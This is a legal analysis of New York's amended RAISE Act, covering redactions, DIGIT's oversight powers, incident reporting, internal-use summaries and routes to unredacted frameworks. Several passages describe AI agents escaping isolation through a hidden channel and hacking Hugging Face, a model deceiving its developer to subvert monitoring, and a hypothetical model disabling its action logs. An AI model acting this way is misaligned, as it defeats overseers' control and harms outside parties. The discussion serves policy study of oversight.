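The 2026 text doesn't require a developer to show officials the information it has kept. It also drops the 2025 requirement to send officials the redacted version, which they and the public can read on the developer's website.

The amendment also removed the duty to keep detailed test records. Instead, when a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The public benefits, since the 2025 text did not require a developer to publish any results, but investigators are worse off. An expert could have used the old records to repeat a test and check the company's conclusion. A summary may give only the conclusion, and the Act no longer requires the company to keep the data behind it.

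The Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services has no role in the new law. Cooley describes oversight as shifting from the Division to the DFS office. Incident reports did move there, but no one received the Division's right to read protocols. Cooley points out that DFS has experience with cybersecurity and incident reporting, while the Division's work on terrorism might have made it a better judge of a test involving biological weapons.

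The Attorney General has also lost the power to seek an injunction or a declaration under the Act. Section 1427 provides only for civil penalties, although Gluck's chart lists both remedies under it. An injunction is less necessary without a right of access, but it would still have been useful against excessive redactions. If a court found that a company had no good reason to redact a passage, it could impose a penalty under § 1427 but could not use that section to order the company to publish the passage. Section 1424 preserves any remedies available under other laws.

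New York also left out the part of California's SB 53 that protects safety staff who report dangers to the attorney general. An employee who knows what a developer redacted is one of the few people who could tell an official who has no right to see it. MultiState notes that most major developers are in California, so SB 53 protects many of these employees.

| | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
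| Officials' access to the full safety document | On request, redacted only where federal law requires | None |
| Copy sent to officials | Redacted copy to the Attorney General and the Division | None required |
| Explanation of redactions | None required | Their character and justification, as far as the reasons for redacting permit |
| What the developer must keep | Complete protocol and records of revisions | The redacted information |
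| Retention period | While a model is deployed, plus five years | Five years |
| Test records | Enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests | None required, but large developers publish summaries of results |
| Maximum penalty for failing to keep the document | $10 million, then $30 million | None listed |
| Court orders under the Act | Injunction or declaration | None |

Ending the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases also changes what an official could do with an unredacted document. Under the 2025 text, the Attorney General could have used a lax protocol as evidence that a developer's safeguards were inadequate. Under the 2026 text, a lax framework is lawful if it covers the ten subjects in detail and the company describes it honestly and follows it. The Attorney General would mainly need the redacted passages to check whether the company had kept its promises.

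### Whether the state can enforce the retention duty

Section 1427, which appears in full on the New York State Senate's site, lists the failures for which the Attorney General can seek a penalty. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document that the Act requires, makes a false or misleading statement that § 1421(4) forbids, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. Failure to retain redacted information is not on the list. Under the 2025 text, any violation of § 1421 could lead to a penalty, so a developer that destroyed its protocol would have risked $10 million. The omission probably came from California's SB 53 too, since Gluck's summary of that law's penalties lists much the same failures and does not mention retention.

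The penalties in § 1427 apply only to large developers. Davis Polk (2026) noted that, as a result, nobody can enforce the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk against smaller frontier developers. A start-up with $100 million in revenue must also keep whatever it redacts from its model reports, but § 1427 provides no penalty if it doesn't.

The Attorney General has a better case against a large developer that redacts without good reason, because § 1427 refers to a "compliant" document. A framework has to describe its ten subjects in detail, and one that redacts a threshold doesn't describe that threshold. Section 1421(5) allows the redaction only if it was necessary for one of the listed purposes. If it wasn't, or if the company gave no explanation when it could have, the company has arguably failed to publish a compliant framework.

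The Attorney General's reading is more convincing, because otherwise the word "compliant" would have little effect, and a company could publish ten headings with all the text under them redacted and face no penalty. A developer would reply that § 1427 lists its violations one by one and does not mention improper redactions, and that courts tend to read penalty provisions narrowly. The Attorney General could prove fairly easily that an explanation was missing, because anyone can see that it is. It would be much harder for her to prove that a redaction was unnecessary without having read the passage.

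This argument does not work well for retention. A framework that was compliant when the company published it does not become defective because someone deletes a file two years later. The Attorney General could argue that keeping the information is a condition of being allowed to redact it, since the duties to explain and to retain appear in the same sentence, but a court would probably want clearer wording before imposing a penalty. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if the company's framework promised to keep unredacted copies, because breaking that promise would be a listed violation. The company could also face sanctions under the ordinary rules on evidence if it destroyed the passages when it expected a lawsuit.

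A dishonest explanation could also bring a penalty under § 1421(4), which forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company might violate it by labeling a passage a national security matter when the passage describes a gap in its testing. The Act excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that was merely overcautious would not be liable. The 2025 text required proof that the company had acted knowingly, but it also covered misleading omissions. The 2026 text drops both the knowledge requirement and the reference to omissions.

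Where a penalty is available, it is small for companies of this size. The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large. Because the violation is failing to publish a compliant document, a framework with thirty unjustified redactions probably counts as one violation.

### The bioweapons threshold under the 2026 text

The developer in the earlier example tests its models on planning the production of a dangerous virus and commits to withhold any model that beats internet search by more than 40 points. In January 2027 it publishes the framework with the number redacted and a note beside it, "numerical threshold, withheld to protect public safety". That probably satisfies § 1421(5), since public safety is a permitted ground and the note states what kind of information was removed and why.

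The Attorney General reads the note on the company's website. Unlike the 2025 text, the 2026 text gives her no right to request the number, so the company can refuse to provide it without breaking the Act.

In March the company tests a new model, finds a gap of 45 points and releases the model anyway. It has failed to comply with its own framework and could owe up to $1 million. It must also publish a summary of the test results. If it reports the 45 points, readers still won't know that the limit was 40. It might redact the result too, on the same ground. If it wrote that the model had stayed within the limit, it would also have made a false statement, but outsiders couldn't tell.

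A year later, the company reviews its framework and raises the limit to 60 points. This is presumably a material change, so the company has thirty days to publish the new version with a justification. It can redact the new limit and any part of the justification that would reveal it. The old limit of 40 points, which would prove that the March release broke the framework, now exists only in the company's files. The company must keep it until January 2032. If someone deletes it in 2029, the company will have violated § 1421(5), but § 1427 lists no penalty for that.

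## What the oversight office receives without asking

Large frontier developers must send DIGIT a disclosure statement about the company and regular summaries of the risks from models they use in-house. All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. None of these filings has to include the passages a developer redacted from its framework. The risk summaries could be the most informative of the three, but the law sets no minimum content for them.

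### DIGIT's staff, money and portal

The statute refers to an office within DFS that carries out the Act and reports to the superintendent, who heads the department. It never uses the name DIGIT, which Hochul announced in her State of the State program earlier in 2026, according to the radio station WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

Spangler reported that Marc Gilman, the deputy director hired in September, was head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company in California, and teaches compliance at Fordham Law School. That background suits an office whose first job is to collect filings, but judging the quality of a company's biological weapons test takes other skills. WRFA reported that DFS employees with expertise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and that more full-time staff would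 join DIGIT in the following weeks and months. The Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which lost its right to read safety protocols, is in the group of agencies Hochul convened to implement the Act, so DIGIT can at least consult people who work on terrorism.

Large frontier developers pay for DIGIT's work. DFS charges each of them a "pro rata" share of the cost of administering the Act, including indirect costs. The Act doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If DFS spent $6 million in a year and six companies had registered, an equal split would cost each of them $1 million, while a split by revenue would charge the biggest most of the total. The Act also doesn't cap the total, so DFS could in principle hire expensive specialists to read the filings and charge the developers for them.

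The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. It requires a login, and the state's announcement named no registered companies, as the news site Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted two days later. DFS has also put up a web page called "Information for Frontier Developers".

DIGIT must publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The Act sets no date, and there was no sign of a list in early December. The list will help outsiders see who is covered, which they can't always tell now because a company's revenue is often public but the amount of computing behind its models often isn't. A company missing from the list might not be covered or might not have filed.

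| Document | Who sends it | When | Who can penalize a failure to send it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | Before operating in New York, then at least every two years | DIGIT, and probably the Attorney General |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours | Attorney General, against large developers only |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Attorney General |

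### The disclosure statement

Under § 1428, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs. Unlike a typical licensing rule, the Act gives DIGIT no standard for turning a developer away, and none of the items it lists for the statement concern safety.

The developer must give its identity, every name it does business under, and the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices. It must also name three contacts. The main contact is responsible for "receiving" inquiries about the Act from DIGIT and other agencies, but the section has no provision on answering them.

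The ownership disclosure rules are stricter for private companies. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of at least 50 percent, and most public companies have none. A start-up that goes public could therefore go from listing many investors to listing none.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model is transferred. The statements show who owns each private developer, but not how many frontier models it has trained or whether it is using an unreleased one. DIGIT could fix this fairly easily by asking for a list of models on the form, and possibly for a good deal more, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office".

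The Act requires DIGIT to publish a list of developers, and their contact details are the only information it must leave out. This suggests that DIGIT could also publish the ownership information, though the Act doesn't require it to.

### DIGIT's penalty of $1,000 a day

DIGIT itself can impose penalties only over the disclosure statement and its accompanying payment. After notice and a hearing, it can charge a developer $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file a statement or correct false information in one. A statement that leaves out a major owner should count as a failure to file, since the penalty applies to a disclosure "as required by this section".

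The rule on late payment is less clear. DIGIT can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean the debt itself or an equal sum on top of it. If it means only the debt, a developer loses nothing by paying late.

At $1,000 a day, a company that never registered would owe $365,000 a year, less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of any large frontier developer. A company deciding whether to register faces a larger risk from the Attorney General, who can seek $1 million for a first violation, an amount DIGIT's penalty would take 1,000 days to reach. She could probably sue over a missing disclosure statement as well, because § 1427 covers failure to transmit a document the Act requires and, under § 1428, DIGIT's penalties are in addition to any others.

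DIGIT can penalize a company for giving a false address, but it can't impose the daily penalty for a late incident report, an empty internal-use summary or a framework with half its text redacted. If a company sends no risk summary, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Her new team for such cases is the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the Attorney General's Economic Justice Division, according to EconoTimes. The unit was still hiring in November.

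### Critical safety incidents

The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

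The last kind doesn't count if it happens during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior. It is the only kind that can occur before anyone is harmed, so it is the only early warning on the list. Bot Mutiny omits this kind from its summary of the definition.

A developer therefore doesn't have to report the theft of a model's weights to DIGIT unless somebody is hurt as a result, even if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of the most capable model in the world. The 2025 text was broader. It covered the theft or escape of model weights, a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Any of these was reportable if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured.

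A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The second trigger stops a company from delaying its report by prolonging its own investigation. But a developer that monitors its models poorly will learn less and so have less to report.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours, but that authority doesn't have to be DIGIT.

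An incident report can be very short. DIGIT's reporting form must cover the date, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use. The Act does not require the developer to name the model, explain the cause, attach logs or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but doesn't have to. DIGIT must review every report from a developer, but § 1422 gives it no express power to ask follow-up questions. It may consider adopting a rule that requires more information after an incident.

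A federal reporting system could replace part of this. DIGIT may designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to New York's, and a developer could then comply by following the federal rules. The developer would have to send each report to the federal authorities and a copy to DIGIT at the same time.

Members of the public can report incidents too, though DIGIT doesn't have to review what they send. An employee could use this route to report things an outsider couldn't know, such as whether the model was in internal use. In September, the Attorney General's office also publicized a portal for tech workers with information about dangerous AI development, as Spangler reported.

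### Whether the July breakout would count

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a case that shows how narrow the definition is. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

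Suppose the same thing happened in February 2027 and nobody was hurt. The two kinds of incident that require death or injury would not apply, and the materialization of a catastrophic risk probably would not either. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed ways for such a risk to arise, but an intrusion at one company would normally cause far fewer casualties or much less damage than the definition requires. An alternative reading, that any harm is enough once a model has carried out an attack of the listed kind, seems unlikely to be the intended one because it would cover a great many small hacks.

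The remaining possibility is deception, which would require the agents to have used "deceptive techniques" against the developer. Finding a hidden channel and using it to break out of isolation subverts the developer's controls, but whether it is deceptive is arguable, and breaking out in plain view of the monitors would not qualify. The breakout would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and the company would be the first to judge whether it did. The exception for evaluations would probably not apply, because the test measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit deception of the developer.

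A cautious company would report such an event anyway, and its lawyers would probably advise it to. Still, it is odd that a developer could make a reasonable case for not reporting the next one to Gilman's office. Hochul introduced Gilman to the press after several breakouts of this kind, which Spangler said had fed worries about increasingly autonomous models.

### The internal-use summary

Narayan also explains why the state would want to know about models the public can't use. AI companies often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Companies don't publish a transparency report for such a model until they deploy it, so the internal-use summary may be the only regular account of it that the government receives.

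Section 1422(2) requires a large frontier developer to send DIGIT a summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from using its frontier models in-house. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer requests in writing and DIGIT accepts. The clause comes from California's SB 53, which lets the developer specify the alternative schedule itself. In New York, a company that wanted to report once a year would need DIGIT's approval.

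Developers have to file only summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and only of assessments that concern internal use. The company keeps the full assessment, including its test results and reasoning. WRFA and Spangler both overstated the duty in their press accounts when they wrote that developers must file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk.

The Act does not say what the confidential summary for DIGIT must contain. This is surprising, because it does specify the contents of the summaries that large developers publish when they release a model. Confidentiality would have made it easier to require more in the summary for DIGIT. The New York State Legislature prescribed the ownership section of the disclosure statement in far greater detail.

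Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write most of its code. In the first quarter of 2027, the developer runs 200 trials to see whether the model will disable the logs of its actions, and it does in six. The developer's staff write a forty-page assessment, argue about it, and conclude that the risk is acceptable because a second monitoring system caught all six attempts. The developer then writes to DIGIT, "We assessed one model in internal use for its ability to circumvent oversight and concluded that catastrophic risk was low."

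That sentence probably satisfies § 1422(2), because it is an accurate summary. An official reading it would not learn which model was tested, that there were 200 trials, that the model disabled the logs in six of them, or that the company's own staff disagreed. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for failing to transmit a "compliant" document, but she would struggle to show that such a short summary was not compliant, because the Act sets no minimum standard for summaries. Her best argument would be that a summary has to convey the main findings, and that six attempts to disable the logs were surely one of them. A court might well accept this in an extreme case.

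She could also use the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which covers the summaries because it isn't limited to published documents. The company would have broken the Act if it had written that the model "showed no attempts to circumvent oversight". Omitting the six attempts is harder to penalize. An incomplete account can be misleading, but the company would answer that it gave its honest conclusion and that the law required no more.

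The Act does not require the developer to keep the forty-page assessment. Developers must retain information for five years only if they redacted it from a document they published, and an unpublished assessment has no redactions. By the time an official became suspicious of the short summary, the company might lawfully have deleted the full assessment.

The summaries could still be useful. A company that wants a good relationship with its regulator may send much more than one sentence, and a series of summaries would let DIGIT see when a developer's account of its own risks changed. DIGIT could also compare developers. If four described their tests over several pages and a fifth sent one line each quarter, DIGIT could ask the fifth company's contact why. The company wouldn't have to reply, but a refusal would be informative and would give DIGIT a reason to set minimum contents for the summaries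 by rule.

### Developers that make no assessment

A developer could argue from the phrase "any assessment" that it need not submit a summary for a quarter in which it assessed nothing. On the wording alone, this is probably right, because "any" ordinarily means "if there is one" and the subdivision does not itself require assessments. If DIGIT asked about the missing summary, the developer could answer that it had no assessment to summarize.

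A large developer can't avoid assessments altogether, though, because its framework must describe in detail how it handles "assessing and managing" catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when it decides whether to use a model extensively in-house. If a framework said that the company makes no such assessments, the Attorney General could argue that it didn't meet these requirements. If the company promises an assessment in its framework and then skips it, it has failed to comply with the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

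Because the company writes the framework and chooses how often to assess, it might promise an assessment only before each new model goes into wide internal use. It could assess a model in January, use it for the rest of the year and send DIGIT a single summary. The model might meanwhile gain new tools and take on more of the company's work, but those changes would not trigger another assessment unless the framework required one.

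The Act doesn't define "extensive" internal use, so a company could also define it to exclude a research team of fifty people running a model around the clock. DIGIT would see that definition in the published framework, unless the company had found grounds to redact it.

When no summary arrives, DIGIT will have trouble telling why. The developer may have had nothing to assess, skipped an assessment it had promised, or made one and not sent the summary. Only the last two are violations. An official can check the timetable in the developer's framework, but a vague timetable would be of little help. DIGIT could solve much of this by asking every large developer for a short statement each quarter, even if only to confirm that it had made no assessment. A developer that wanted DIGIT to agree to a different schedule would find that hard to refuse, but DIGIT would probably need a rule for developers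 content to report every three months.

### The annual report from 2028

From 1 January 2028, DIGIT must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report must also include relevant developments, any information that DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and any changes to the Act that it recommends. DIGIT could, for example, recommend that the legislature restore officials' access to unredacted frameworks.

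The Act only requires DIGIT to send this report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and the senior members of two legislative committees, though WRFA calls it public. It will probably become public anyway, since DIGIT has to leave out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Anonymity will be hard to preserve with so few companies. If the first report mentions a single incident involving internal use, people who follow the industry may well guess whose model it was, and DIGIT may respond by writing less. The Act doesn't require DIGIT to report on the internal-use summaries. Six developers on the normal schedule could send it 24 summaries in 2027, and the legislature might not learn what any of them contained.

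### The research center at Binghamton

Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research the day the portal opened. The center is based at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). SUNY described the center's purpose as foundational research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. The center is meant to test advanced models independently and develop tools and standards for judging them. According to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026), the questions for its researchers include whether AI systems can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results.

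More than 80 scientists will take part in Binghamton University's AI safety research center while remaining at their own institutions, according to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). The interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University. The center began with $25 million from SUNY and $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of Bloomberg. It will use the computers of Empire AI, the state's $500 million research computing program.

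At the launch, Hochul said that the stakes were too high to "simply take AI companies at their word". Yet all three documents that DIGIT receives consist of what a company chooses to tell it. The center will work with DIGIT at the state's request and could check some of those statements. But it will help review the published versions of developers' frameworks, so its scientists will see the same redactions as everyone else.

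The Act does not mention the center and gives it no right to a developer's documents or models. Its scientists can test a released model as any customer can, but they would need the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards removed. They also cannot count on seeing the internal-use summaries, because DIGIT must try to limit access to "personnel authorized to know the information" and most of the center's scientists will work for universities.

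In the bioweapons example, the company released a model with a gap of 45 points, though its own limit was 40. If it redacted both figures, the center's biologists could still help DIGIT by running their own trial of the released model with volunteers, at some expense. They might find a gap of about 45 points, and could tell DIGIT that this was worrying and that the company's published account of its test left out things an expert would want to know. But they couldn't tell DIGIT that the company had broken its promise, because the limit would still be redacted. DIGIT wouldn't find this in its own files either, because the release was not a critical safety incident, and the company had no obvious reason to mention a test of what customers might do with the model in a summary about internal use.

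## How the state could still obtain unredacted documents

The 2026 text gives New York officials no right to see redacted material on request, but they have other ways to obtain it. DIGIT can ask the company for it or adopt a rule requiring developers to submit their complete frameworks. The Attorney General can subpoena the material, or sue the company and demand it during the lawsuit. DFS can also issue subpoenas, but possibly not to an AI company that sells no financial product. A subpoena from the Attorney General is probably the fastest way to force a company to produce a particular page, but only a rule would routinely give the state every large developer's complete framework.

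Suppose the company in the bioweapons example has published its framework with the numerical limit redacted "to protect public safety". In June 2027, scientists at the Binghamton center finish their own trial of the company's released model and find that people using it score about 45 points higher than people using internet search. DIGIT's staff wonder whether the company's limit was lower than that, and whether public safety was the real reason for hiding it, so they want to see the unredacted page.

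| Route | Who acts | What it could reach | Developer's main objection | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | DIGIT | Whatever the company agrees to show | The Act requires no answer | Days or weeks |
| Rule under § 1429 | DIGIT | Every large developer's complete framework, perhaps test results | The legislature repealed the right of access | Six months to over a year |
| DFS subpoena | Superintendent of DFS | Documents relevant to an investigation | DFS has no power to investigate redactions | Weeks, or many months if the company goes to court |
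| Attorney General's subpoena | Attorney General | Framework, test records, correspondence | She has no factual basis for suspicion | Weeks, or many months if the company goes to court |
| Penalty lawsuit | Attorney General | Anything material to the case | The complaint describes no violation | A year or more |

The times are rough estimates, since nobody has yet tried any of these routes under the Act.

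### Asking the company

DIGIT would probably start by writing to the contact named in the company's disclosure statement. The company doesn't have to reply, but it might agree to show an official the unredacted page on a screen or in its own offices, since it will need DIGIT's goodwill. DIGIT decides whether to accept a less frequent schedule for internal-use summaries, can write new rules, and can take its doubts to the Attorney General.

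The company also has reasons to refuse. The Act's FOIL exemption covers incident reports and internal-use reports but does not mention frameworks, so the company's lawyers would worry that others could request the page. The page is also evidence against the company, since it shows a limit of 40 points for a model that scored 45. DIGIT could infer only a little from a refusal, because a cautious company might refuse on principle even if its redaction were justified.

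DIGIT could learn more by asking a written question, such as whether the released model stayed within the limit stated on the redacted page. The company wouldn't have to answer, but the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements would cover any answer it gave, so a false or misleading "yes" would be a serious legal risk. Declining to comment would give the Attorney General a reason to look more closely.

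### A rule under section 1429

In the New York State Senate's copy of the amendment, the Act's rulemaking section has two sentences. The first authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the Act "as needed". The second lets DIGIT "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements that would aid safety and transparency. Its examples are information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office".

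The rulemaking section permits DFS to issue rules but does not require it to, and it mentions reporting and publication but not standards for how safe a model must be. The law firm Alston & Bird therefore overstates the section when it describes DFS as "charged with issuing rules and setting standards" for the safety of frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California's SB 53 gives no comparable rulemaking power to the agency that oversees it.

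Press coverage up to early December 2026 mentions no proposed rule under § 1429. Spangler reported that when Hochul introduced Gilman in September, she said the state could look into safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", but his article mentions no plan to collect complete frameworks.

DIGIT's best argument that a rule on "transmission" would reach the redacted passages comes from the Act's definitions. The Act defines a framework as a developer's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, which describes the company's working document rather than the copy on its website. The Act permits redactions when a developer "publishes documents", and sending a document to a government office isn't publishing it. A rule that covered only the public version would also achieve little, since DIGIT can already download that version.

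A developer would reply that the 2025 text required developers to "transmit" their redacted protocols to officials, even though those versions were public, and to "grant" officials access to the fuller ones. "Transmission" in § 1429 may therefore refer only to sending the redacted version. The developer could add that § 1421(5) requires it to retain what it redacts but not to show that material to the state, and that the legislature could have required both in the same sentence if it had wanted the state to see those passages.

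The word "consider" is another difficulty. A developer could argue that it lets DIGIT study new requirements but not adopt them, so that DIGIT would have to recommend them to the legislature, which it could do in its annual report. That reading is hard to accept because the sentence is in a section headed "Rulemaking authority", and DIGIT wouldn't need statutory authority just to study new requirements.

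DIGIT's argument is slightly stronger. Even if "transmission" means only the redacted copy, the list of examples is "not limited to" the items it names, and a redacted threshold is surely information that would help safety.

Section 1429 gives weaker support for a rule on test records, because it doesn't mention record-keeping and the amendment dropped the duty to keep such records. DIGIT would be safer requiring each large developer to report the score and threshold for every test that the developer summarizes in public. In the example, DIGIT would then have both the 45 and the 40, which is all it needs, though an outside expert still couldn't repeat the test.

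### How a court would judge the rule

A developer that objected to the rule could ask a court to annul it, and would rely mainly on *Boreali v. Axelrod*, a 1987 decision of the Court of Appeals, New York's highest court. A state health council had banned smoking in many indoor public places under a statute that let it regulate almost anything affecting public health. The court struck down the ban because the council had made policy that belonged to the legislature. Four circumstances persuaded it:

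- the council had weighed health against economic interests, with exemptions that had nothing to do with health;
- it had written its rules on a clean slate, without guidance from the legislature;
- the legislature had tried repeatedly to agree on the question and failed;
- the rules had required no special expertise in health.

The court doesn't treat these as a checklist, and in later cases it has upheld some rules and struck down others. In 2014 it struck down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks. In *Garcia v. New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene* (2018), it upheld a flu vaccine requirement for young children in child care, because the legislature had given the city's health board power over vaccinations. In 2022 it upheld a DFS rule requiring insurance agents to act in their customers' best interests when recommending life insurance or annuities, though DFS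 has much older and broader powers over insurance than over AI.

A rule requiring complete frameworks looks more like the vaccine requirement than the smoking ban. The legislature passed a detailed law about frameworks and named their transmission as a subject for DIGIT to address. DFS also routinely decides which documents it needs and how to store them securely, though judging a biological weapons test is not part of its ordinary work.

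The developer's best argument is that the legislature enacted a right of access and then repealed it, which looks more like a decision than the legislature's mere failure to act in *Boreali*. But the bill that repealed the right also created § 1429, so a court could equally conclude that the legislature had left the question to DIGIT. Neither the governor nor the sponsors published an explanation that would settle which reading is correct.

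The developer could also argue that the legislature weighed secrecy against openness when it listed the permitted grounds for redaction, and that DIGIT may not strike a different balance. This would be a good objection to a rule that limited what companies may hide from the public, but it has less force against a rule about copies that only officials read.

A court would therefore probably uphold a rule requiring complete frameworks if it exempted material that federal law protects. A rule requiring raw test records is more doubtful, but a court could strike down that requirement and leave the others in force. In *LeadingAge New York v. Shah* (2018), the Court of Appeals upheld a regulation's limit on using state money for executive pay at health care providers but struck down its limit on pay from other sources.

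### How long a rule would take

A section of the Financial Services Law listed in vLex's *Financial Services* requires DFS to follow the State Administrative Procedure Act when it makes rules. DFS must publish its proposal and allow at least 60 days for comment, plus another 45 if it substantially revises the proposal. In an emergency, it can adopt a rule that takes effect at once and lapses after 90 days unless renewed. DFS would have to explain why public safety or welfare couldn't wait, and doubts about one redaction probably wouldn't justify an emergency rule.

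The department's cybersecurity rules give an idea of how long its rulemaking usually takes. DFS proposed its first cybersecurity regulation in September 2016, and it took effect in March 2017. A major amendment took from November 2022 to November 2023, after an earlier round of comments on a draft.

If DIGIT proposed a rule in September 2027 and moved at the faster speed, complete frameworks might start to arrive in March 2028. By then, the company in the example will have raised its limit from 40 points to 60. If the rule covers only current frameworks, DIGIT will see only the limit of 60, and a model released with a score of 45 will appear to have been within the limit. The rule would have to cover earlier versions as well, at least for as long as developers must retain the redacted passages.

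DIGIT might be able to obtain unredacted frameworks through the registration form. It decides what the disclosure statement must contain, so it could require the complete framework and enforce that requirement itself through its daily penalty. But a company that registers by January 2027 needn't renew for two years unless its details change. The company could also object that everything else in the statement concerns its identity, ownership and contacts, and that such a large new duty needs a properly adopted rule even if DIGIT imposes it through the form.

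### The cybersecurity regulation as a model

DIGIT could borrow wording from Part 500 of title 23 of New York's regulations, the DFS cybersecurity regulation, which already requires financial firms to keep records and show them to the department. According to a DFS resource page, Part 500 covers companies that need a license, registration or other permission to operate under New York's banking, insurance or financial services statutes. The RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law, so an AI developer doesn't come under Part 500 merely by registering with DIGIT.

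Under Section 500.2 of the regulation, all documentation and information relevant to a firm's cybersecurity program "shall be made available to the superintendent upon request". Section 500.17 requires each firm to certify every year that it materially complied with the regulation, or to acknowledge that it didn't. The firm must keep the supporting records for five years "for examination and inspection by the department upon request". Neither provision lets a firm hold back trade secrets, and DFS doesn't have to suspect a violation before asking.

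Section 1421(5) of the RAISE Act has the same five-year period but no right of inspection to go with it. A rule could add one:

> A large frontier developer shall keep the complete text of its frontier AI framework, including earlier versions, for five years and make it available to the office upon request, with redactions only where federal law requires them. It shall also keep the records supporting each assessment that it summarizes in a transparency report and let the office examine them upon request.

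The first sentence would more or less restore the repealed access clause, with DIGIT in place of the Attorney General and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. The second would go further than the 2025 text, which gave officials no right to test records. A court would be more likely to strike down the second sentence than the first.

DFS had stronger legal authority for Part 500 than DIGIT would have for this rule. DFS licenses most of the firms that Part 500 covers, and it could already examine the books of banks and insurers before it wrote the regulation. DIGIT only registers developers, and the Act gives it no general power to examine them.

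Loring (2026), in *New York's RAISE Act*, told the law firm Jones Walker's readers to expect DFS to examine AI developers about as intensely as it does financial firms, including with "detailed document requests". That prediction looks premature, because DIGIT has no routine way to make such requests without a new rule. Loring wrote on 2 January, four days before legislators introduced the amendment, and based his prediction partly on the duties in the 2025 text. After Hochul signed the amendment, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote only that DFS "may seek" a leading role on AI like the one it has in cybersecurity.

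### A subpoena from the Department of Financial Services

DFS might not need a rule if it could use the subpoena power it already has. *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 306*, as published by Public.Law, lets the superintendent, or someone the superintendent authorizes to conduct a hearing or investigation, order the production of any records the superintendent "deems relevant to the inquiry". FindLaw's copy of the section, *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records*, includes a provision making it a misdemeanor to disobey such a subpoena, which is a stronger penalty than any in the RAISE Act.

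However, § 306 gives DFS only a tool for investigating, and its authority to investigate must come from elsewhere. The most likely source is § 404, which applies when the department's financial frauds and consumer protection unit has a reasonable suspicion of fraud or misconduct. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 404*, the misconduct may concern banking law, insurance law, the Financial Services Law itself, or "other laws pursuant to which the superintendent has investigatory or enforcement powers". The superintendent then "may undertake an investigation", according to the text on the legal website LegalFix.

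DFS could argue that the RAISE Act is now one of those other laws. DIGIT, which reports to the superintendent, has enforcement power because it can impose penalties over disclosure statements, and § 404 doesn't limit an investigation to the particular provision that the department enforces. Justia's *Powers of the Superintendent* (2020) also supports the wider reading, since it gives the superintendent whatever powers "any other law of this state" confers.

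A developer would point out that the same section describes the superintendent's general power to investigate in terms of people who use financial products. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 402*, the legislature's stated purpose for the article containing § 404 was to uncover and eliminate financial fraud, which has nothing to do with a biological weapons threshold. The developer could add that the RAISE Act gives its enforcement power to "the office", not the superintendent, and leaves unjustified redactions entirely to the Attorney General.

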